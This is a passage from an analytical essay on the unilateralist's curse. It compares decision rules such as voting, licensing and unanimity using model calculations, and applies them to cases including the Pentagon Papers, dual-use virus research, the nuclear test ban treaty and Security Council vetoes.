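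Others' restraint is also informative only if they have considered the initiative and decided against it. In 1939 Rotblat assumed, correctly, that other physicists were doing similar experiments. But from their silence alone he could not have told whether they had seen the danger and kept quiet or had not yet noticed that a bomb was possible. Governments face the same difficulty when research is secret. If a state hears nothing from a rival, the rival may have decided against the research, may have tried and failed, or may be about to succeed.

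Open restraint over a long period should be easier to interpret. Cohen and Li think it plausible that people draw better conclusions from events they have observed than from hypothetical ones. If nineteen governments have publicly studied and rejected a sunshade, the twentieth can read their reasons instead of having to imagine them.

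## What rules would prevent the mistake, and would they stop too much?

People who reason alone correct for the curse only partly, so Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule called the principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should act or block alone less often, by just enough that the group would have no bias towards action or inaction if every member followed the principle.

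The principle sets a goal but doesn't specify how to reach it. Each actor can privately require a higher estimate before going ahead. Actors can also share their information, defer to a law or custom that settles who decides, hold a majority vote, or act only if they expect that a majority would agree.

Deferring and voting don't require anyone to change their mind. A scientist can stay convinced that the majority is wrong and still accept its decision. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought", and their 2013 paper compares it to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's defence of authority. Raz held that people should normally accept an authority if obeying it brings them closer to what they ought to do than following their own judgement would.

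### Why even an arbitrary decider helps

Suppose a group agrees that only its tallest member may decide whether to take an initiative. This removes the curse, because height has nothing to do with optimism. The tallest member is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it, so the group makes the same mistakes as a lone actor, however many members it has.

Nobody would seriously adopt this rule, and it gives no protection if the tallest member has poor judgement. But it shows that a group can remove the bias without becoming any wiser. Bostrom and colleagues use the same model as before to compare it with other ways for five actors to decide. The results below are for initiatives worth −1 and +1.

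| How five actors decide | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative missed | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | Nothing |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% | To know who is tallest |
| Each requires an estimate above about 1.13 | 8% | 5% | To know how many others there are and how they decide |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | A vote that everyone obeys |
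| They average all their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | Full and honest sharing |

Own calculations from Bostrom and colleagues' model.

Every rule in the table stops more good initiatives than acting alone does. A majority vote stops about three more in every hundred good initiatives, but the group avoids more than half of the harmful ones. Averaging does only slightly better than voting, so most of the benefit comes from no longer letting the most optimistic member decide.

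### Sharing information

Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning a first line of defence. But the actors may not know who the others are, or the information may be too dangerous to share. Talking to everyone also takes time and money, and people often still disagree after reading the same briefing and discussing it at length.

Scientists also have a reason to keep their plans to themselves, since prizes go to whoever publishes first. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that current incentives discourage researchers from getting early advice. Colleagues may not hear of a risky experiment until the researcher has finished it.

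Partial sharing takes less effort than full sharing. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that anyone with a promising idea should ask why nobody has carried it out. Others may have thought of it and found a flaw.

Actors who still disagree can bargain. In the essay's example, one organisation wants to start a movement for AI rights and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both would prefer patient technical work to both campaigns running at once, so they can agree to drop both. Neither has to persuade the other, but each needs something to offer and some reason to trust that the other will keep the deal.

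### Holding a vote

Under the voting rule, anyone in a unilateralist situation should press for a majority vote among those who could take the initiative, then accept the result and encourage others to accept it. The outcome then depends on the middle estimate, so a member who is wildly wrong has no more influence than one who is slightly wrong.

A vote works only if the outvoted actors obey it. If five actors vote but one of them will go ahead anyway when its own estimate is favourable, the chance that the harmful initiative happens rises from 3% to 17%. That is slightly higher than if one arbitrarily chosen actor decided for the group, so a single defector cancels the advantage of voting.

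It is also unclear who should vote. Limiting the vote to actors capable of taking the initiative often makes the voters easy to identify, but it may favour action. Some people could have acquired the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the initiative was a bad idea, so the vote leaves out some of the strongest opponents. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine three capable actors who favour an initiative by two to one, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. Counting only the three actors' votes seems hard to defend in that case.

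In a wider vote, outsiders may lack the facts they need. People can't judge whether to publish a method for making HIV airborne without knowing something about the method, but telling them would in effect publish it. In a note to their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts could imagine how informed outsiders would vote. This avoids the leak but leaves the decision with the experts.

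### Guessing how a vote would go

Actors who can't communicate could each follow the rule of going ahead only if they think a majority would agree. If everyone guesses correctly, the result is the same as in a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues think the rule would help somewhat even if the guesses were poor, provided the optimists realise they are unusually optimistic.

That is a demanding condition. In the model, an actor whose only evidence is its own favourable estimate should expect most of the others to have favourable estimates too. It would then go ahead, just as it would without the rule. The rule makes a difference only if the actor has separate evidence of what the others think, such as public statements.

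Even with such evidence, the curse can return if actors misjudge each other's opinions. If each of five actors independently misreads the majority view 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one will wrongly believe it has majority support. The risk falls to about 8% if actors must also favour the initiative themselves. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because people tend to assume that others agree with them, so those in favour are the most likely to believe wrongly that the majority is too.

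### What a government can add

The remaining rule is to defer to existing institutions if everyone doing so would remove the bias. People may accept this more readily than a new procedure, since they already obey many of these institutions. The institutions need not have legal force. In the early 2000s, some scientists feared that two published studies, one on a modified mousepox virus and one on building poliovirus from chemicals, could help people make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to take outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have reduced the problem.

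If no suitable institution exists, the actors can set one up, as American biologists did when they paused work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. But a government can create rules in several ways without everyone's agreement.

A licence replaces many separate decisions with one. The licensing agency decides for everyone, as the tallest member of the group would, but the government can choose the agency's staff for their expertise and require them to consult others. If the agency's experts vote, the public gets most of the benefit of a majority vote even though the companies that want to act never meet.

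A fine for acting without permission works even on people who have never heard of the curse, because the government does the difficult reasoning for them when it sets the fine. If each of five actors counted the fine as a loss of 1.13 units, each would go ahead only if its estimate were higher than 1.13, the best threshold in the table.

Making people pay for the damage they cause is less effective here. It changes the behaviour of those who would otherwise ignore harm to others, but a sincere optimist expects to cause no harm and therefore to pay nothing. It works better if the law also requires insurance, because the insurer makes its own estimate of the risk. Even with insurance, though, no court would be left to award damages after an existential catastrophe.

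Courts can also stop a particular act before it happens. Licences, fines and court orders all apply to people who reject the rule, which matters a great deal when a single defector can undo a vote.

Governments can also block worthwhile initiatives. If an initiative worth +1 needs approval from three separate agencies, each as accurate as a lone actor, at least one will refuse about 40% of the time, as in the spoiler case. An agency can lean towards refusal, perhaps because the public blames it for accidents but not for missed benefits. If it underrates every proposal by one unit, it will reject half of those worth +1.

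### Would the principle have held back progress?

In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that their principle of conformity could stop too much. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries opposed them, and they find it "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have made history better. Their example is Galileo, who on one reading of the principle should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. They call this implication embarrassing but doubt that his was a true unilateralist situation.

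One of their replies is that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. This is plausible, but confirming it would require counting the forgotten failures.

Another reply is that acting alone may have done good because other pressures held people back too much. The model supports this. Suppose that everyone in a group of five underrates new ideas by two units, so that an idea worth +1 looks, on average, worth −1. A majority will then approve it only 3% of the time, but at least one member will go ahead 58% of the time. An idea worth −1 looks so bad that the chance of anyone trying it is below 1%. In a group this hostile to new ideas, acting alone is much better than voting.

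The 2013 paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. A bad betting strategy seems unlikely to keep paying off for centuries if the bets are separate, but these bets may all have depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well. In that case they amounted to one large bet, and a single unwise bet can easily win.

If acting alone succeeded in the past by luck, people should adopt the principle now. If it succeeded because it offset a tendency to defer too much, they should adopt the principle only where that tendency has gone. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that it has largely gone in science, where people now admire independence.

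*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) suggests that part of the human tendency to conform may be a sensible response to the curse. If this instinct were strong enough, a further principle would make people too timid. The eight experiments by Lewis, Allen and colleagues, with 1,518 participants including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers, found that people avoided being solely responsible for a bad outcome and sometimes turned down options that looked good. This pressure against acting alone was usually too weak to cancel the curse, but it reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

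These results are evidence against the idea that people today are generally too timid to need the principle. They are less informative about whistleblowers and heretics, who can face prison, because participants in a scenario study don't take that risk.

The historical objection therefore limits the principle but doesn't refute it. Following the principle means removing a group's bias, and in a group that already leans heavily towards inaction, this may require members to act alone more often than a vote would allow.

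### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Both versions of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues discuss a leak as an example. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, commissioned a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Correll's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), 36 analysts worked on it and only 15 copies existed. Daniel Ellsberg, one of the analysts, later read a copy at RAND, a research centre that did defence work. He thought it proved that four presidents had lied about the war, and in October 1969 he began secretly photocopying it.

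Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the study thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet, which many people would regard as the wrong outcome.

Their main reply is that the electorate could be wider, since many outsiders might have voted for the leak. A survey from late June 1971, about two weeks after *The New York Times* began publishing the papers, offers a partial test (Gallup, 2021). Among the 57% of adults who had heard of the articles, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing and 29% the wrong thing.

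*The Polls* (1971), a review of surveys in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, describes a Harris survey that asked a different question and got a different answer. In it, 70% agreed that newspapers should not publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security, but 58% also agreed that a democracy has to tell people the truth about how it got into the war. Someone imagining a vote beforehand could have predicted either result, depending on the question they had in mind. Imagining a vote of the wider electorate would therefore support Ellsberg's leak, but it would also give any would-be leaker a good deal of freedom to choose a question that wins a majority.

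A better defence of Ellsberg is that his colleagues' silence may have been only weak evidence that the leak was a mistake. He expected to face up to 115 years in prison. Many of his colleagues may have stayed silent because of the penalty or out of loyalty, without concluding that the public was better off not knowing.

Ellsberg also acted less unilaterally than the story suggests, because he first tried people with more authority than he had. As Correll recounts, he offered the papers to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, and to Senators William Fulbright and George McGovern, but none of them took up the offer. When he went to the press, he held back four volumes on diplomacy so that nobody could accuse him of damaging the peace negotiations. This also limited the harm he would do if he was wrong.

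Publishing the Pentagon Papers seems to have done little harm. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, said in 1989 that he saw no trace of a threat to national security in what the newspapers had published. Correll thinks the papers had little or no effect on the rest of the war, so the benefit lay mostly in what citizens learned about their government.

The case is a counterexample to a rule that counts only insiders' votes, but not to the principle of conformity. Under that principle, an actor should adjust for the evidence that others' restraint provides, and restraint that comes from fear provides little.

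### The defence of acting alone

In the LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) goes further than these replies, arguing that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks. Hornbein expects the existing pressures against acting alone to last as long as human nature does. People conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, institutions punish dissent, and finding a better way of doing anything is already hard. On this view, a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle.

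The essay's examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. These admirable acts have little to do with the curse, which arises when people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Schindler and the Nazi authorities had no such shared goal. The authorities' opposition was not evidence about whether rescuing people was good, so the principle gave him no reason to hold back. A comment below the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers.

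Ignaz Semmelweis, another of the essay's examples, is more relevant. He was a nineteenth-century doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands before treating patients. They presumably shared his goal of keeping patients alive, but most of them rejected the idea, and he was right. However, a hospital that tries handwashing can stop if it doesn't work, and the curse matters least when people can undo a mistake. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that acting alone can be beneficial when the actor bears the burdens and everyone shares the benefits.

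Hornbein accepts that some areas need caution, such as sharing weapons technology, but thinks that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there because people already understand the dangers. But the staff of *The Progressive* and Joseph Rotblat meant well and knew that their subject was dangerous, and they still decided to speak.

The essay is right that people who want to stop something should argue from specific harms, not from a vague rule of thumb. The curse only gives a reason to discount a favourable judgement that others with the same information and goals don't share, and it can't show that a proposal is bad.

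### Silencing someone is also acting alone

Some critics suspect that people invoke the curse to justify censorship. Anyone who does this is using only half of the principle, which applies equally to blocking an action and taking one. A reviewer who suppresses an essay that the other reviewers think harmless is acting unilaterally, just like a writer who publishes an essay that others think harmful. Such suppression is a form of the heckler's veto, in which one objector can stop someone from speaking.

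The probabilities mirror those for action. If each of five reviewers can reject an essay, and each makes the usual errors, they have a 58% chance of suppressing one worth +1. A majority vote lowers this to 3%. So although an organisation worried about dangerous publications has good reason to review them, it has little reason to give every reviewer a veto.

Publishing first and letting readers vote to hide bad posts can work for ordinary mistakes. This doesn't work for a weapon recipe or someone's home address, because readers may copy it before the vote hides it. A veto on such posts could be justified if the possible harm is much greater than the benefit, but the reason would then be the size of the harm, not the curse.

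The argument defeats the one-sided version of the principle, in which the cautious may always overrule the bold. It leaves the principle itself intact.

### Deference and independent judgement

A majority is only as reliable as the separate judgements behind it. Another comment under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. An action the guru supports would have majority support, but that support would rest on one person's judgement. If the other 10% follow many different teachers and all agree that the guru is wrong, their agreement could be better evidence. So a habit of deferring to majority votes may make those votes unreliable.

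The comment's answer is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan. This is good advice but harder to follow than it sounds, because people who never expect to act on an unpopular conclusion have less reason to work it out carefully, and colleagues may punish them for the opinion as readily as for acting on it. A secret ballot helps, as does asking people for their estimates before they hear anyone else's. The difficulty of following this advice doesn't justify letting the most optimistic member decide.

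### Making powerful groups stronger

In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues raised another worry, which they left out of the 2016 version. The principle helps groups act together, and some groups do less harm when they can't. Their example is a mafia cartel that any one boss could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he feels like it. But the bosses may believe they are serving the common good, and under the principle they should then stay.

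Governments can have the same problem. The officials who classified the Pentagon Papers marked them "Top Secret—Sensitive". Correll explains that "Sensitive" was not an official classification, and that the officials added it to signal that the contents could be embarrassing. A rule of deferring to existing institutions would have protected real military secrets, but it would also have spared those officials embarrassment.

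This objection is harder to answer than the others, because members of a harmful group will struggle to see that it is harmful. Including outsiders in the decision reduces the danger, as do courts and legislatures that can overrule the group. The objection is stronger against deferring to a group that is accountable only to itself than against deferring to institutions that the people affected can change.

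### Where institutions already cope

Armstrong argues that institutions already limit the curse in most of ordinary life. If so, a new principle would add little there except delay. A market economy depends on people who pursue ideas that most others think worthless. Most of these people will fail, so the curse is a fair warning to each of them, but society still gains from their attempts. Courts, politics and universities likewise set biased people against each other and often get good results. This can work even when everyone involved is overconfident, as long as the system catches their errors.

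The curse matters mainly where the system doesn't catch mistakes. Armstrong's example of an under-regulated field is leaded petrol. Governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect or control pollution, so nothing protected the public from the designer's mistake. The designer should therefore have been much more careful than someone whose product would go through modern safety tests.

The danger of a new technology depends partly on how fast it spreads. If a small company releases a harmful product, regulators can probably withdraw it later. A large company can reach so many people at once that a popular but harmful product may be very hard to withdraw. Armstrong concludes that large companies have more reason to distrust their first judgement.

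One example of research that risks a rare catastrophe is making flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers cited internal reviews, reviews by scientists with similar priorities, and the general value of knowledge. These defences are reasonable for ordinary research, but the review system developed to deal with ordinary problems, and there is no reason to expect it to be good at assessing a tiny chance of a pandemic.

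Of all the objections, Armstrong's narrows the principle the most, and it is largely convincing. Most people who want to start a business or publish a theory can ignore the curse.

Safeguards on dangerous virus research, however, can be patchy. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that existing security measures in biology are poorly suited to managing dangerous information. In January 2018 a journal published a method for building horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from scratch. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) warns that the same techniques apply directly to recreating smallpox.

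Since 2012, the United States has required federal agencies that fund life sciences research to identify and manage the risk that others will misuse it, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. But the horsepox team, who wanted to develop a vaccine, were Canadian academics with money from the pharmaceutical industry (Epstein, 2023, *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*). The rule covered only research funded by American agencies, so it did not apply to them.

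## Why does the problem return between nations?

Even if the American research rule had covered private money, it would not have applied to the horsepox team, because the team worked in Canada. A government may decide sensibly for everyone under its authority, but other governments can still decide differently. Bostrom and colleagues therefore warned that, without international law, deferring to national laws only moves the curse to the level of nations.

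One example is the gene drive, a technique that passes an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half. It might make mosquitoes unable to spread malaria, though scientists disagree about the risks. A national regulator could hear every laboratory's case before deciding whether to allow a release. But mosquitoes cross borders, so neighbouring countries would get the altered gene whatever their own regulators had decided.

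### National rules and the most permissive state

An extension of the earlier model gives an idea of how much national rules achieve. Suppose a country has twenty laboratories, any of which could launch an initiative worth −1, and the errors in their estimates of its value have a correlation of 0.5. With no rule, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If the government instead collects all twenty estimates and acts on the average, the chance that the initiative goes ahead falls to about 8%.

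Now suppose that several countries do this, each with twenty laboratories of its own.

| How the countries decide | One country | Five countries | Twenty countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory decides for itself | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| Each country acts on its own average | 8% | 35% | 83% |
| All countries act on one joint average | 8% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead. Own calculations, assuming that the errors in one country are independent of those in another.

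The national rules are worth having because, with five countries, they cut the risk from near certainty to about a third. But that is still four times the risk in a single country, and with twenty countries the curse is almost as strong as it would be without the rules. Consulting more laboratories would barely help. Even if each of the five governments averaged an unlimited number of estimates, the risk would still be about 34%, because averaging can't remove an error that the whole country shares.

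The result also depends heavily on the least careful country. If four of the five governments keep to their averages and the fifth lets its laboratories decide for themselves, the chance of a launch rises from 35% to about 76%. In practice, the chance could rise further, because a company that one government turns down may move to a country that will let it proceed.

The problem is smaller when countries share errors. If shared errors made up half of the variation in the national averages, the chance of a launch would be 25% with five countries and 47% with twenty. If all the countries always made the same error, the chance would be 8% for any number of countries. But shared errors also reduce what countries can gain by deciding together. With half of the variation shared, a joint average of five countries would approve the harmful initiative about 4% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their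 errors were independent.

### One approval, three or five

Coordinating countries is harder than coordinating laboratories within one country, because a government can impose its decision on a laboratory that disagrees, while a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A rule for the whole world therefore tends to need every state's consent, which brings in the spoiler case, where a single state can block the rule.

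Suppose five states, each as accurate as a lone actor in the original model, consider one initiative worth −1 and another worth +1. The chance that each initiative goes ahead depends on how many states must approve it.

| Approvals needed | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 99.99% |
| Three | 3% | 97% |
| Four | 0.3% | 82% |
| Five | 0.01% | 42% |

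Own calculations from Bostrom and colleagues' model.

Requiring all five approvals makes the group miss good initiatives as often as requiring only one makes it launch bad ones. On average, the group gains 0.42 from the pair of initiatives under either rule, compared with 0.94 under a simple majority. Unanimity is the better of these two rules whenever a wrong launch does more harm than a missed opportunity. That is clearly true of an experiment that might cause human extinction, and a 58% chance of forgoing a useful experiment could be acceptable to avoid that risk.

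Requiring unanimity has a different effect on a treaty against such an experiment, because the treaty is beneficial and any one state can block it. If the treaty fails, each state remains free to act. Suppose the five states consider a ban on the harmful initiative that needs all five signatures, and each state signs if it judges the initiative harmful. All five will sign 42% of the time, but in those cases none of them would have gone ahead anyway. In the other 58%, at least one state thinks the initiative is good, refuses to sign, and launches it. The chance of harm is therefore 58%, the same as without a treaty.

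This bleak result depends on the states' opinions staying the same throughout the negotiations. Armstrong takes a more relaxed view of international politics because he hopes those opinions will change. A state may also sign a ban it considers mistaken in return for something else it wants.

A treaty can also hold states to a judgement they might later change. If five governments reviewed the initiative every year for four years, making new errors each time, the chance that at least one would launch it would be 97%. If a ban took effect whenever all five judged the initiative harmful in the first year, and nobody could leave, the chance would stay at the first year's 58%. But states usually keep the right to withdraw. The treaty banning nuclear tests, for instance, lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, as Peace and Health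 Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains.

### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

That treaty shows how requiring everyone's consent can stop an agreement. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty*, negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. By June 1996 there was a final draft that an overwhelming majority of the members were ready to support, but India refused to join a consensus on the text or let the conference send it to the General Assembly.

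Australia got round this by taking an identical draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. But the text contained a second, stricter unanimity rule, under which the treaty comes into force only after all 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, these were the states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time of the negotiations.

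If 44 states judged a good treaty independently, and each was right 84% of the time, as in the model, they would all approve it about once in 2,000 attempts. For an even chance of success, each would have to be right 98.4% of the time. Real states don't judge independently, but the arithmetic suggests that unanimous approval is very hard to get. So far 35 of the 44 have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

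India's refusal was partly about the common good, at least by its own account. In August 1996 its representative, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that the draft contained no commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons and banned only explosions, so advanced countries could keep developing new weapons with computer simulations. *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (UN Information Service, 1996) also records her complaint about the list of states required for the treaty to enter into force. After India had decided not to back the treaty, other countries changed the conditions for entry into force, apparently to put pressure on India. Ghose called it unprecedented to deny a sovereign country its "right of voluntary consent".

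Pakistan's representative, Munir Akram, thought the draft had many of the same faults but was prepared to endorse it as a first step. He blamed one country for the failure and accused its leaders of wanting to keep the option of testing. Pakistan is India's rival and has still not signed the treaty itself. But it is reasonable to guess that India's view of the treaty's merits and its interest in having a bomb both gave it reason to oppose the treaty, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

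One refusal can also lead to another. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and Russia ratified it the following year. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In the model, states make mistakes independently. But where every state's consent is required, a government that doubts the others will join has less reason to accept the political damage of joining.

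The treaty has done some good. Of more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than twelve took place in the past three decades, and the signatories have built a worldwide system to detect explosions. So states can show restraint without a binding agreement. But any one of them can end that restraint alone, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

### The Security Council

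If a state broke the test ban, the last resort under the treaty would be to bring the matter to the United Nations, in practice the Security Council, which can issue decisions that bind every member state. A substantive resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). On the model's assumptions, all five would approve a good resolution only 42% of the time.

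Bostrom and colleagues call the UN Security Council a frequent source of spoiling and note that governments often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

More recent vetoes follow the same pattern. In June 2025 fourteen members voted for an immediate and permanent ceasefire in Gaza, and only the United States voted against it (UN Geneva, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025). The United States objected that the text did not tie the ceasefire to the release of hostages and would embolden Hamas (Africanews, *US vetoes UN Security Council resolution demanding Gaza ceasefire*, 2025). In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, which eleven members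 supported (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026). Russia's representative argued that the resolution would set a dangerous precedent for international law (Interfax, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

Some of these arguments may be sincere, but vetoes cluster by subject and among the five members, which they would not do if they came mainly from honest errors. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 58 draft resolutions that vetoes have blocked since 2000, of which 18 concerned Syria and 19 the rest of the Middle East, including the Palestinian question. The United States vetoed 17 of those 19. In 2024, Russia cast four of the eight vetoes, the United States three and China one. This pattern looks much more like states protecting allies and interests than like random pessimism,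 so the Council is only partly an example of the spoiler case in the strict sense.

The official count also excludes some blocking. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the "pocket veto", in which members weaken a draft or never put it to a vote because they expect a permanent member to reject it. These cases leave few written records, so nobody knows how many there are.

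The veto is also hard to limit, because the states that hold it would have to agree. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members not to use it in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the proposal, but France is the only permanent member that does. Amending the UN Charter would require the consent of all five.

### Why states keep the veto

A simple majority does much better than unanimity in the model. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) offer an explanation for why states accept unanimity anyway. Most models of voting assume that somebody will enforce the result, but nobody enforces votes between states. A government that loses a vote therefore complies only if it would lose more in future cooperation by defying the result than it would gain now.

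Their simplest example has two countries and a joint project that works only if both take part. Each country would get a benefit of 1, but the project would cost one country 0.5 and the other 1.2. Together they would gain 0.3, so before knowing which would face the higher cost, both should want a rule under which the project goes ahead. Once they know, the second country will refuse because it would lose 0.2. If the two expect many such choices, with the higher cost falling sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, the second country may accept its loss to keep the arrangement going. Otherwise the best rule they can sustain is unanimity, which needs no enforcement because neither country has to act against its own wishes.

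In this model, majority rule is easier to sustain if governments are stable, if the organisation makes decisions often and if its members usually agree. For some intermediate levels of patience, the best arrangement is a majority vote on minor questions and unanimity on major ones. Real organisations often use similar rules. *Lit review of some international organisations*, an informal survey, finds the strictest rules where money or security is at stake. NATO requires unanimity. The European Union requires it on tax and security but decides many other questions by a qualified majority.

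The countries in Maggi and Morelli's model disagree because their interests differ, not because they have misjudged the common good. But a government that believes a vote has gone disastrously wrong has at least as much reason to defy it. Decisions about existential risks are also rare and have enormous stakes. The model predicts that majority rule is hardest to maintain under these conditions, but they also make it most dangerous to leave the decision to the most optimistic state.

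The evidence for the theory is mixed. Maggi and Morelli say that organisations tend to move from unanimity to majority rule and not back. But Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in decisions by consensus. The idea that states fear being outvoted has better support. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, and found that those deciding by majority or weighted vote were more likely to give members a right to leave than those deciding unanimously. A right to leave makes majority rule easier to accept, but in a unilateralist situation the state most likely to leave is the one the vote was supposed to restrain.

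Posner and Sykes (2014) are more hopeful. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, they argue that the underlying problem is intellectual rather than political, because nobody has found a voting system that is efficient and also protects each member's legitimate interests. Better rules could help, but would not by themselves make an outvoted state comply.

### A veto that states use less often

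One improvement on unanimity would let every state keep its veto. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, compare ordinary unanimity with majority rules that include a veto power. Under these rules, a member with mild doubts can vote against a proposal without vetoing it, and save the veto for proposals it finds unacceptable. They prove that such rules are better for the members than the usual forms of unanimity. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, they also report strong support from laboratory experiments for a similar rule, which lets members abstain without blocking a decision.

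The gain can be large. Suppose a proposal needs the support of three of the five states in the earlier example, and a state vetoes it only if that state's estimate is below −1. The good initiative then goes ahead 87% of the time instead of 42%, while the harmful one goes ahead 0.6% of the time instead of 0.01%.

The rule works only if states hold back their vetoes when their doubts are mild. Permanent members of the Security Council can already abstain without blocking a resolution, yet the Council still often deadlocks. The rule allows for differences in states' confidence, but it can't do much about a state that finds a proposal unacceptable because of its own interests. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a supermajority rule for free drivers, whose interests do conflict.

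### Which states should have a vote?

A vote limited to capable states can be badly biased. Suppose that twenty states assess a technology whose true value is −1, and only those whose first estimate is favourable develop it. On average, about three will. If only they can vote, those three may unanimously approve a technology that the other seventeen rejected.

The test ban shows how much the result of a majority vote can depend on which states are counted. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, including Israel, which has never confirmed having them, only France and the United Kingdom have ratified the treaty. Of the 44 states with reactors, which could be expected to know something about the subject, 35 have ratified. Worldwide, 179 states have ratified. Ratification isn't quite a vote on whether a treaty is good, since some governments are waiting for others. Even so, under majority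 rule the states with nuclear weapons would reject the treaty, while either of the wider groups would approve it.

Giving a vote to everyone whom an initiative would affect is difficult between states. If each state has one vote, Tonga has as much say as India. If votes depend on population or wealth, a few large countries dominate. Powerful states have also been unwilling to let the majority bind them. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, they made sure that resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, would not be binding. The United States apparently stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because developing countries would not accept weighted votes.

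Occasionally a capable state agrees to share a decision it could have made alone. The United States could have built a communications satellite system by itself, but it helped to create an international organisation, Intelsat, partly because this looked better. Under the first agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could reach without any European votes, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it.

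The last dispute is about a state that wants to vote but won't accept the result. Imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to follow a majority vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. Bostrom and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that it may be unfair to let the fifth influence the others without making the same sacrifice, and that excluding it might encourage states to accept the results of votes.

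The UN Charter has a somewhat similar rule that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. Council members have ignored this rule for decades. In March 2026, Liechtenstein and thirteen other states circulated a draft resolution to revive it, according to Security Council Report. The rule's purpose is slightly different, since the worry is that a party will vote in its own interest, not that it will defy the outcome.

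Excluding the fifth nation from the vote may be fair, but it doesn't reduce the immediate danger. If the project is worth −1 and the others still need three approvals, the chance that it happens is 17% with or without the fifth nation's vote, because that nation goes ahead whenever it favours the project and its vote against changes nothing. To lower the risk much further, the other four would have to persuade the fifth or give it a reason to hold back.

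## What else makes agreement between states hard to reach and keep?

A government can deter a company by threatening to fine it. Nobody has that power over states, so other states have to give a state some other reason to hold back. This is difficult even when they all want the same thing and one of them has misjudged an initiative. It is harder when their aims differ, because a state may understand the harm and still go ahead if most of it falls on others.

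### No common enforcer

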